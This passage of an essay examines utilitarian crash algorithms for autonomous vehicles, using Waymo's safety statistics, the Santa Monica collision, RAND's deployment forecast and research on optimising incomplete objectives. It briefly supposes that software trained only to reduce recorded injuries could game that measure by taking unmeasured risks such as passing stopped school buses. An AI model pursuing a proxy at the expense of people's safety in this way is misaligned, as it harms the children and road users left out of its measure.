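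| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

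Waymo plots its own confidence intervals on charts. The intervals above are rough recalculations from the counts. They treat the benchmark as exact, so they account only for chance variation in small counts. If the benchmark is badly chosen, the true reduction could fall outside them.

This table counts crashes, which is not quite what a utilitarian wants to count. A crash that injures five people counts once, under its worst injury, because federal crash reports give only the worst injury, not the number of people hurt.

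### How fair is the benchmark?

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars covered from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report a dent to anyone. The researchers therefore read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Across all companies, they answered yes or maybe for only 22% of incidents.

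On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but there were only three such crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. The study's judgements were independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports.

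Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap exists because Waymo corrects for crashes that people never report to the police, which it puts at 32% of all injury crashes. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting seems better in principle, because a taxi fleet spends little time in quiet suburbs, but it makes the result depend heavily on a statistical adjustment.

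A crude stress test is to compare Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with Teoh and colleagues' overall human rate of 1.49, without any correction. Even this comparison, which is unfair to Waymo, still shows a reduction of about 55%, down from 82%.

Another criticism is that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". For a utilitarian, the right comparison depends on what the robotaxi replaces. If it replaces a trip by a sober professional driver, the gain is smaller than the one in the table. Waymo knows of no public data on the crash rates of taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

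Many of the cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human ones. Waymo answers, convincingly, that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. The age of Waymo's cars does not explain much of the difference either. In a study Waymo did with the insurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

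### Why deaths need far more miles

Most discussions of crash algorithms focus on deaths, but the fleet's record provides much less evidence about deaths than about injuries. Over about 222 billion miles, Teoh and colleagues counted 330,541 human drivers in crashes with nonfatal injuries and 4,895 in fatal ones. Those counts equal 1.49 drivers per million miles in nonfatal injury crashes and 0.022 in fatal crashes, or one driver in a fatal crash every 45 million miles.

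Suppose a fleet really does crash half as often as human drivers. If humans would have had eight crashes over some distance and the fleet has four, luck is a reasonable explanation, because a fleet no better than humans would have four or fewer about 10% of the time. With sixteen expected and eight observed, that probability drops to about 2%, which is low enough for the usual 95% standard. So the fleet has to drive far enough for sixteen expected human crashes:

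$$\text{miles needed} = \frac{16}{\text{human crashes per mile}}$$

This comes to about 11 million miles for injuries and about 730 million for deaths, which is nearly three times what Waymo has driven. A larger reduction would take fewer miles to detect.

At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not list deaths separately, but its count of three crashes with serious injury or death includes any fatal ones, except those for which it could not get a police report. Chance could explain the difference if all three were fatal, but is an unlikely explanation if none were. Average drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

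Waymo points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulation reproduces a crash.

### What Waymo discloses about weighing people

Waymo does not appear to have published any weights for the risk to a passenger, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Such weights may not exist, because a learned model generates its cars' trajectories.

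Waymo has said more about how it tests new software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes tests, most of them simulated, in which another road user causes an emergency, such as by running a red light. The software has to do at least as well as a model of an attentive human driver, measured by collisions and serious injuries.

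It has to meet this standard within each group of scenarios, which Waymo sorts by the type of conflict and by who the other party is. An update that made the cars safer for passengers but more dangerous for cyclists should fail, even if total injuries fell. In that respect the test is stricter than the utilitarian criterion, which would let a gain for one group offset a loss to another. The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they happen on the road, so the results are not an estimate of total harm. Nor can an outsider tell from a pass in each group what the car would do if it could protect its passenger only by endangering a cyclist.

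Other American operators disclose less. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because the others release little or no mileage data and no national rule requires them to. Companies had also blacked out parts of nearly all the crash accounts, and a few completely. A utilitarian therefore can't inspect the formula or the results for those other fleets.

### A child in Santa Monica

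On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The girl got out of a car in a queue of traffic and hurried across the road in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. The girl had minor injuries.

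Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car hit the child at under 6 mph and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference matters a great deal to a child. The Robot Report notes that the 14 mph figure is difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

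The attentive human is a computer model, and Waymo's standard one is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It assumes a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it appears, with a response time fitted to data on real drivers. Testers simulate braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keep the best result, although a real driver would have to pick one. Kusano and colleagues say that nobody drives this attentively all the time. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake.

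NIEON is therefore a demanding standard for reactions. If the car and the modelled human brake equally hard, the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from braking about 0.3 seconds earlier.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects that such a model measures what happens once the child is visible and ignores how cautious the driver should have been before that. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby, and a careful driver would have slowed down for them. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also reports his remark that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

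A short calculation supports him. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the distance that took the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have brought it to a complete stop from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, the car would have stopped before it reached her. The modelled human driver, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from about 10 mph. Both estimates assume that she would have run out at the same distance from the car and that both drivers would have braked as hard as before. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per 100 metres.

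Waymo may well be right that its car did better than an attentive human would have at the same speed, but the car may still have been going too fast for the street. A planner that minimised expected harm would account for the chance of a hidden child when setting the car's speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

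### RAND's forecast about waiting

Waymo could build its injury record only by putting cars on public roads before it had one. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are just 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* models 500 scenarios, which differ in how the cars are introduced, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve. Introducing the cars early, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of deaths over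 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

The large estimates of lives saved by early deployment depend on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are in use. Crashes involving human drivers kill nearly 40,000 people a year in the United States. In a hypothetical example, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers and do a tenth of all driving would save about 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over ten years. Cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600 a year with the same share. If the early cars never improved, a country that had waited ten years for the better ones would make up the 4,000 lives lost by waiting in about fifteen months.

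Deploying a bad system early could delay a good later one. The Uber and Cruise crashes damaged public confidence and helped to end both programmes, and a full utilitarian calculation would have to include the chance of such a delay.

RAND's numbers are also an old forecast, made three years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Waymo has already passed the 75% threshold for injury crashes by its own benchmark, although not in the stress test above. No one yet knows whether it has done so for deaths. The choice between 10% and 75% now matters mostly for companies with weaker records or no record that outsiders can check.

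### Who bears the remaining injuries

The total has fallen by 82%, but some types of crash have fallen much more than others.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Share of human total | Share of Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 39% | 8% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 17% | 48% |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 | 5% | 13% |
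| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist injured | 201 | 24 | 20% | 13% |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash whose rate falls faster than the total makes up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. Rear-end crashes have fallen more slowly, so they are now almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo car, as happened in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle cases in Teoh and colleagues' data. The people hurt in such crashes are Waymo's passengers, who can do nothing to prevent them, and the people in the car behind. Sudden braking for pedestrians may contribute to these crashes, but there is no sign that it has made them more common than among human drivers.

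Waymo's figures do not support the Munich group's fear that manufacturers would shift risk onto people outside the car, since pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up a smaller share of the injury crashes than with human drivers. But these categories do not separate children from adults or one neighbourhood from another, and a group that is a small part of the total could become worse off while the total improved.

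The counts also mix injuries that the car could have prevented with injuries it could not. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report of a crash involving a cyclist in Miami Beach in July 2026. Another car hit the cyclist during a U-turn and threw the bicycle against a Waymo car that had already stopped. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's most serious category contains only three crashes, so one more like this would raise the count by a third.

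The injury record leaves out other dangers, such as Waymo's cars repeatedly driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Koopman thinks the available data suggest that the cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers in this situation.

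Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents add nothing to the injury count. A utilitarian who counts expected harm would still include the risk they posed, nearly all of it to schoolchildren. If each pass had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a child, a hundred passes would amount to 0.01 expected deaths, but the injury record would most likely show none.

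## What the cases leave out, and when an omission changes the decision

Waymo's injury record shows how often its cars hurt people, but not what the software took into account in any one decision. The research algorithms, crash investigations and legal rules reveal more about that. A utilitarian calculation requires five inputs: who is present, how likely each collision is, how severe the injuries would be, a common scale for comparing them, and the later consequences. None of the cases supplies all five. In the table, "rough" marks an approximation.

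| Case | Who is present | Probability | Severity | Common scale | Later effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midlands steering system | Yes | No, every collision is certain | Rough, from speed or crumpling | Yes, five cost levels | No |
| Munich planner | Rough, one per vehicle | Rough, only doubt about others' movements | Rough, chance of a serious injury | Injuries only, weights open | Only a discount meant to deter recklessness |
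| Voting system | Yes, with age, gender and health | No, every outcome is certain | No, deaths only | Yes, averaged public choices | No |
| Uber, 2018 | Rough, with wrong classifications | Rough, one path per object | No hard braking just to soften an impact | None reported | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | Rough, lost the woman under the car | Rough, only collisions with itself | Rough, to decide how to stop | None reported | Danger of blocking a lane |
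| German Act and ordinance | Detection required, no rule on counting | Required, no method given | Required, but personal characteristics forbidden | Life first, the rest open | Not mentioned |
| UN Regulation 157 | Numbers cannot justify steering into someone | Required for a swerve, no threshold | Required for a swerve, no measure | None | Not mentioned |
| Waymo | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tests measure serious injuries | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

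The two algorithms that count people exactly treat every collision as certain, while the Munich planner estimates probabilities but not the number of people in a vehicle. The exact counts were entered by hand in a simulation or a questionnaire. Noothigattu and colleagues also used age, gender and health because the Moral Machine's questions covered them, but the German Act would bar a car from using them.

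### Six causes of omission

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI systems to drafting contracts, since both require translating a goal into terms that someone or something can carry out. Parts of the goal get lost in that translation for different reasons, and better technology would help with only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Would better technology remove it? |
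|---|---|---|
| The car cannot sense it | The number of people in an oncoming car | Largely |
| The car cannot predict it | Whether a truck driver will steer back in time | Partly |
| The car cannot compute it in time | A detailed simulation of the crash | Yes |
| Nobody agrees on its weight | A death compared with a lifelong disability | No |
| The law excludes it | A pedestrian's age | No |
| Nobody thought of it | Another car throwing someone into the road | Not by itself |

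Better sensors would help most if they worked equally well for everyone. Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that detection software may struggle to recognise people with darker skin, and that lidar detects trucks more easily than pedestrians. A crash algorithm cannot take into account a person the car has not detected, so a fault in perception can have the same effect as a discriminatory weighting that nobody chose and that the law would forbid.

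Prediction can improve too, but no sensor can detect a decision that a truck driver has not yet made. Computing time is an easier problem. Poszler and colleagues mention that ethical calculations might add about 2 milliseconds per trajectory. If a planner checked 500 trajectories one after another, that would add a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m. Parallel processing and better code should remove most of this delay.

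Technical progress could make the disagreements about weights more pressing. The Munich harm model does not separate death from lifelong disability, and if a model did, somebody would have to rank them. The legal exclusions will also matter more as sensors improve, because cars will have to disregard information they have. Leaving out a characteristic is also an ethical choice, as *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out about the Moral Machine's omission of race and ethnicity.

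Some omissions are decisions to give a factor no weight. Uber's engineers surely knew that a slower impact does less damage, but their software did not take this into account once a collision was unavoidable. Cruise's failure to consider a collision between two other road users looks more like an oversight. Crash reports, simulations and outside critics can uncover such oversights, but nobody can know how many remain.

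An omission can also have more than one cause. If cars transmitted how many people they were carrying, an autonomous vehicle could count the people in an oncoming car. But German law would still leave open whether the vehicle may use that number, and drivers could gain protection by overstating how many people were in their cars.

### Terms that still need a number

Poszler and colleagues tried to turn laws, technical standards and ethical guidelines into one procedure for a car in danger. It has five steps, and the figures here are their illustrations, which they warn readers not to take at face value:

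1. The car generates trajectories and calculates the risk that each one poses to each road user.
2. If it cannot keep everyone's risk below a limit, such as 0.2, it declares a hazard. From then on, only the risk to people counts, and speed and comfort drop out.
3. It rules out trajectories that combine a high probability with grave harm. For example, if the harm to someone is above 0.8, the probability must not be above 0.6.
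4. It multiplies each risk by a factor for the type of road user: 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for motor vehicles.
5. It adds up the total risk and the inequality between road users, weights the two sums and picks the trajectory with the lowest result.

They then list the value-laden terms that still need a figure or a technical measure, including the duties that define a hazard, the limits on probability and harm, the types of road user and their factors, the principles for distributing risk, and the weight of each principle. Even the less controversial terms have competing measures. For example, an engineer could derive the probability of a collision from the time left before it or from the overlap between two predicted paths, and the two methods can give different results.

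Their own example shows how much depends on these choices. A car can hit an oncoming vehicle, the vehicle in front, a pedestrian on the pavement or a wall. The procedure rules out the pedestrian and picks the oncoming vehicle. Before the factors for road users are applied, and counting one person per vehicle, the total risk is 0.49 for the oncoming vehicle and 0.58 for the wall. With two people in the oncoming vehicle, its total rises to 0.73, and the wall becomes the best option for a utilitarian. But the procedure allows the wall only because the example sets the harm limit at 0.7 when a collision is very likely. If the limit were 0.5, the procedure would rule out the wall too, and the vehicle in front would have the lowest remaining total, 0.64.

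Poszler and colleagues suggest several sources for the missing numbers, including expert panels, surveys and the current safety of human drivers. Another possible model is radiation protection, which combines a limit on each person's dose with a limit on the total dose. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed giving the individual limit priority, whereas a utilitarian would give priority to the limit on the total.

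European Union legislation gives 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of driving as an example. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death in about 300 million miles. This is a useful target for a fleet, but it does not translate directly into a limit for a single trajectory, because a fleet could reach the same rate through many tiny risks or a few large ones.

### When an omission changes the choice

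Many omissions make no difference to what the car does. Let *J* be the cost that the software calculates for an option and *M* the cost that it leaves out, so that the full cost is *J* + *M*. The car picks option A because *J*(A) is lower than *J*(B). That is the wrong choice only if

$$M(A) - M(B) > J(B) - J(A)$$

The missing difference between the two options has to oppose the programmed difference and also be larger.

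Suppose an empty autonomous vehicle can either brake in its lane or swerve. If it brakes, it has a 90% chance of hitting a pedestrian at low speed, with a harm of 0.3, so the risk is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If it swerves, it has a 20% chance of hitting an oncoming car, with a harm of 0.9 to each person inside, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 per occupant. Software that counts each vehicle as one road user compares 0.27 with 0.18, so the car swerves.

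If the oncoming car holds three people, the total expected harm from swerving is 0.54, and braking would have been better. The software left out 0.36 of that harm, four times the 0.09 margin by which swerving seemed better. The break-even point is 0.27 / 0.18 = 1.5 occupants, so one passenger in addition to the driver is enough to make swerving the wrong choice.

Under this condition, some omissions are also harmless in a given choice. Anything that is the same under both options cancels out. If the harm model understates every injury by half, the car still makes the same choice between the two collisions, although it will accept too much risk in return for speed. Property damage wouldn't change the choice here either, unless it were very large. If a serious injury counts for $1 million, the lead of 0.09 is worth $90,000, far more than a typical repair bill.

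When an omission changes the choice, the extra harm equals the difference in omitted harm between the two options minus the difference in programmed harm. In the example, that is 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. If the two options are nearly tied, a small omission can reverse the choice, but it then adds little harm.

A real algorithm can be just as sensitive to what it leaves out. Pickering and Burnham (2022) give the complete account of the Midlands steering system in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*. They say a pedestrian's injuries depend on age, the type of vehicle and the speed of the impact, but they hold age and vehicle type fixed to keep the model and the ethics simple. With one passenger and a starting speed of 16 m/s, their car hits a single pedestrian because that has a harm score of 13.4, compared with 16.0 for hitting the barrier.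 If age or the shape of the car made this pedestrian's injuries 20% worse than the formula predicts, the barrier would be the better choice. An engineer could add the shape of the car to the formula, but German law appears to bar adding age.

### Why one more consideration may not help

Adding missing factors to an incomplete criterion one at a time can make decisions worse, because the errors from two omissions may cancel each other out.

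In the example, suppose that two more people are hidden behind the pedestrian and that braking would put them at the same risk. The total expected harm is then 0.81 for braking and still 0.54 for swerving towards the three people in the oncoming car. The original software uses the wrong figure for both options but correctly swerves. If engineers add only the number of people in vehicles, the software compares 0.27 with 0.54, and the car brakes, endangering all three pedestrians. This is an example of the theory of the second best in economics, which holds that when one fault has to remain, correcting another may not be an improvement.

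In San Francisco, Cruise's software took into account the danger that a stopped car poses to other traffic, which most crash algorithms leave out. But it had no record of the woman under the car, so accounting for that danger made the outcome much worse.

Adding a consideration can also do harm if its estimate is unreliable. Suppose that 95% of oncoming cars carry one person and 5% carry three. A car that doesn't count occupants always swerves, which gives an average risk of 0.198. With a perfect count, it would brake for the cars carrying three, and the average would fall to 0.185. But if a camera confuses one person with three in a fifth of cases and the software treats each count as correct, the average rises to 0.204, because the car brakes needlessly for many drivers who are alone.

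The solution is to allow for the camera's errors. When it reports three people, the chance that there really are three is only about 17%, because cars with a single occupant are much more common. The expected number of occupants is then 1.35, still below the break-even point of 1.5, so the car should swerve anyway. Software that accounts for these probabilities does no better or worse with such a poor camera than with none. But it needs to know the error rate, which may be much higher at night or in rain than in the tests.

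Errors in risk estimates become more dangerous when a planner has many options. Suppose 100 trajectories each have a true risk of 0.01, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.002. The lowest estimate will be around 0.005, so the planner will pick a trajectory that is about twice as risky as estimated. Neighbouring trajectories tend to share their errors, which weakens the effect, but choosing the lowest estimate still favours trajectories whose risk the software has underestimated.

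### What happens when a machine optimises an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that leave out part of what matters. In its model, the state of the world, *s*, has *L* attributes, and people's utility, *U*(*s*), rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the state must satisfy a constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. A machine maximises a substitute objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

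The theorem concerns the set of states that are possible and have at least a given utility *u*:

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

Suppose that this set is compact for every *u*, which means roughly that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Then optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens because the machine can always gain a little more of what it measures by giving up something it doesn't measure. These trades may be worthwhile at first, but they keep getting worse, and nothing in the objective makes the machine stop.

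Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but program only the first two. Overall utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

The assumptions hold only in part for a brief emergency manoeuvre. Most importantly, the car chooses once, or a few dozen times, from a limited set of trajectories instead of optimising indefinitely. Within a second or two it has either stopped or hit something. The possible loss is also limited, because a car can injure only the people within its reach, though leaving out a bus full of passengers would still be terrible.

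Braking and turning sometimes do compete, since both use the tires' grip. In many emergencies, however, one action is better for nearly everyone. When Uber's car approached Elaine Herzberg, braking earlier would have had very little downside for other people. The assumption that the objective stays fixed fits an emergency well, since nobody can correct the objective in the last second before a crash.

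So the theorem does not show that a car with an incomplete cost function will choose badly in a crash. It is more relevant to development, where engineers may spend years training and tuning software against the same measures. If a company rewarded its software only for fewer recorded injuries, for instance, its cars might take risks such as passing stopped school buses.

The same article also proves that, for small changes from the current state, a better score on an incomplete objective can be a real improvement. This holds if the objective includes the attributes that matter most at that point, relative to the resources they use, and the machine does not sacrifice an omitted attribute without gaining anything in return. A planner that moves the car 20 cm further from a cyclist could well meet these conditions. A swerve into the next lane is not a small change, so an incomplete formula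 deserves less trust there.

Including every attribute would not be enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection, raised earlier that year, that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that drop attributes altogether, while an objective might include all of them in simplified form. Cross and colleagues then find conditions under which an objective that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic.

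They also give an example with two trains and two switches. Three of the four switch settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, has a true value of 0. Software that rates the first three correctly but rates the collision at 1.0 would pass any test that allows one wrong setting out of four, and would then choose the collision. This proves that such software is possible, but not that it is likely. A planner that compares hundreds of trajectories could fail in the same way if it wrongly rates a single one as harmless.

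Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a milder conclusion for machines of limited ability. In their model, a flawed objective leads to catastrophe only if the machine is very capable, and limiting its abilities to the right degree produces valuable results. They also assume that random or simple behaviour is harmless, as when an untrained robot falls over. That assumption fails for a car at 45 mph, where such behaviour is dangerous. The failures in Tempe and San Francisco happened because the software failed to interpret the situation correctly, not because it pursued its goal too well.

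### Testing a choice and falling back on a simple rule

Engineers can have the software check whether plausible errors would change a choice before the car acts on it, by using a range for each input instead of a single figure. In the example, the chance of hitting the pedestrian might be 70% to 100% and the harm 0.2 to 0.4, so the risk of braking lies between 0.14 and 0.40. If the chance of hitting the oncoming car is 10% to 30% and it carries one to four people, the risk of swerving lies between 0.09 and 1.08. The ranges overlap, so the apparent advantage of swerving is not reliable.

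If the next lane looks empty and the chance of hitting a car there is at most 3%, the risk of swerving is at most 0.03 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.108. That is below the lowest figure for braking, so the swerve passes the test. The result is close to what Regulation 157 requires, but the engineer reaches it by comparing harms rather than forbidding the car to steer into anyone.

A simpler test is whether the chosen option leads by more than the omitted factors could change the gap between the options. If it does, the omissions cannot change the choice. Several results from the Midlands system would fail this test. With two passengers and a starting speed of 12 m/s, the car hits the barrier at a cost of 1.81 because hitting two pedestrians would cost 1.90, a lead of about 5%. Pickering and Burnham also cite an earlier study of motorway crashes in which the masses of the vehicles ahead and behind could change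 the lane that the software selected.

Running ten versions of each calculation for these tests takes ten times as long as running one, but the planner needs to do this only for the few trajectories with the best scores. The tests also cannot cover a consideration nobody has thought of, because no one can give a range for it. To allow for such omissions, an engineer can only make the margin larger than the known ones require, and the car will then reject some swerves that would have helped.

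Cross and colleagues favour limiting the optimisation itself. One such design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one. If one trajectory in a thousand wrongly appears harmless, a normal planner will choose it, while a quantilizer that picks from the best ten has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. In traffic, however, random choices make a car harder for other people to predict.

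When a choice fails the test, the car needs a simple fallback rule, and the obvious one is to brake in its lane. This resembles a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, in which the machine has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If the car stays in its lane, the people in the next lane keep roughly the risk they already had, even if the software has miscounted them. Braking does change the risk to a driver close behind or to passengers standing in a shuttle bus, so engineers still have to consider them when deciding how hard the car should brake.

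The fallback also has to work when the software has misunderstood the scene, since that is often when the car will use it. Uber's one-second delay and Cruise's rule of pulling over both failed this requirement. The delay was safe only if the operator was paying attention, and pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car.

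## Whether it is morally acceptable to use an incomplete criterion

No manufacturer can offer a car with a complete utilitarian criterion, because some of the inputs will always be missing. Manufacturers also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to write a crash algorithm, since every car has one in effect. The alternatives to an incomplete criterion are a better incomplete one, a car that drives more slowly or in fewer places, and a human driver. Anyone defending a particular criterion has to show that it compares well with these.

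### What nobody can know

The simplest defence of using an incomplete criterion is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If no sensor can count the people in an oncoming car, an engineer does nothing wrong by leaving their number out of the crash algorithm.

The psychologist Joshua Greene had called for moral theories that determine exactly which rights people have and which trade-offs are just. In The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars*, the philosopher Daniel Callahan doubted that philosophers could supply them, because circumstances keep changing and drivers, manufacturers and insurers want different things. He called exactness rare "and its claimants suspect", and predicted that society would muddle through without any moral algorithm.

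Programmers have to turn even an incomplete criterion into code before a self-driving car can use it. If the planner has no weight for the risk to a cyclist, it in effect gives that risk a weight of zero.

The defence of impossibility also excuses less than it seems to. Nobody blames a driver for failing to see through fog, but the driver still has a duty to slow down. Similarly, a company whose software cannot detect a child behind a parked car can make the car pass parked cars more slowly. The defence also doesn't excuse what engineers chose to leave out, as when Uber decided that its cars would not brake hard if braking would only soften an impact.

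### A standard of rightness and a decision procedure

A better defence of utilitarianism is that a theory of what makes acts right need not be the method people use to choose them. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, drew this distinction to answer critics who thought the theory unusable. In one of their examples, a man is drowning, and anyone who sits down to compare the benefits of rescuing him and not rescuing him has in effect decided to let him drown.

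The critics also saw an infinite regress. Calculating is itself an act, so a person choosing between A and B has a third option, C, which is to calculate their consequences. Deciding whether to do C requires another calculation, D, and so on. Bales took these difficulties seriously, but he thought they counted against constant calculation as a method, not against the claim that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

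In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) named the two ideas subjective and objective consequentialism. Under subjective consequentialism, people should work out which available act would do the most good and then try to do it. Under objective consequentialism, an act is right if it would in fact do the most good, however the person arrived at it. Someone who accepts the objective version may have good reason to reject the subjective one. For example, the best outcome in some emergencies requires acting before there is time to calculate, so such a person would deliberately develop a habit of acting quickly.

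R. M. Hare made a similar division in *Moral Thinking* between a critical level, where people select principles by their consequences, and an intuitive level, where they follow those principles without calculating. Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* likewise explains why consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules.

A crash algorithm is a good example of this. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7.8 m/s² stops in about 12 m, so it avoids a pedestrian 15 m ahead. If it spends half a second calculating before it brakes, it hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. A utilitarian therefore has a reason to install a rule that makes the car brake at once and leaves out most of the formula.

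However, the distinction shows only that a simple rule can be the right procedure. Any particular rule still has to do better than the alternatives, including equally simple ones. Uber's rule for unavoidable collisions was simple, but "brake as hard as possible" would have been just as simple and less harmful. Bales was defending a moral theory against the objection that people cannot apply it, and his defence does not show that a manufacturer's approximation of the theory is a good one.

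The lack of time also applies only to the car. In Hare's picture one person thinks at both levels, but with an autonomous vehicle the engineers do the critical thinking and the car follows the resulting rule. The engineers have months, so the car's need for a short calculation does not justify a short one when they choose the rule.

The best procedure may not look utilitarian. Railton imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity horribly to the extent that people fail to follow Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, but consequentialism would still be true. Nyholm (2018) gives a more realistic case in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. If people are afraid to ride in cars that minimise total harm, a "clever utilitarian" might recommend cars that protect their owners. These cars would save more lives overall if a harm-minimising rule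 would lead enough people to keep driving their old cars.

A car that follows the best available procedure will sometimes brake when a swerve would have saved someone. By Railton's objective standard, braking was then wrong, although the company was right to program the car that way. Nyholm points out that after a crash people want a moral principle that directly justifies how it happened, and they may not be satisfied to hear that the rule usually works.

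### Starting with an imperfect rule

Waiting for a complete criterion would also lead to more deaths. In RAND's model, introducing the cars early was better than waiting in nearly all conditions, and Waymo's cars already injure far fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance. Geisslinger and colleagues write that perfect solutions will probably never be achieved, but that this should not stop anyone from starting to build ethical considerations into the software. This claim is modest because it concerns only what to put into a planner, not when to release a car. A planner with a rough estimate of a cyclist's risk will usually be better for cyclists than one with no estimate.

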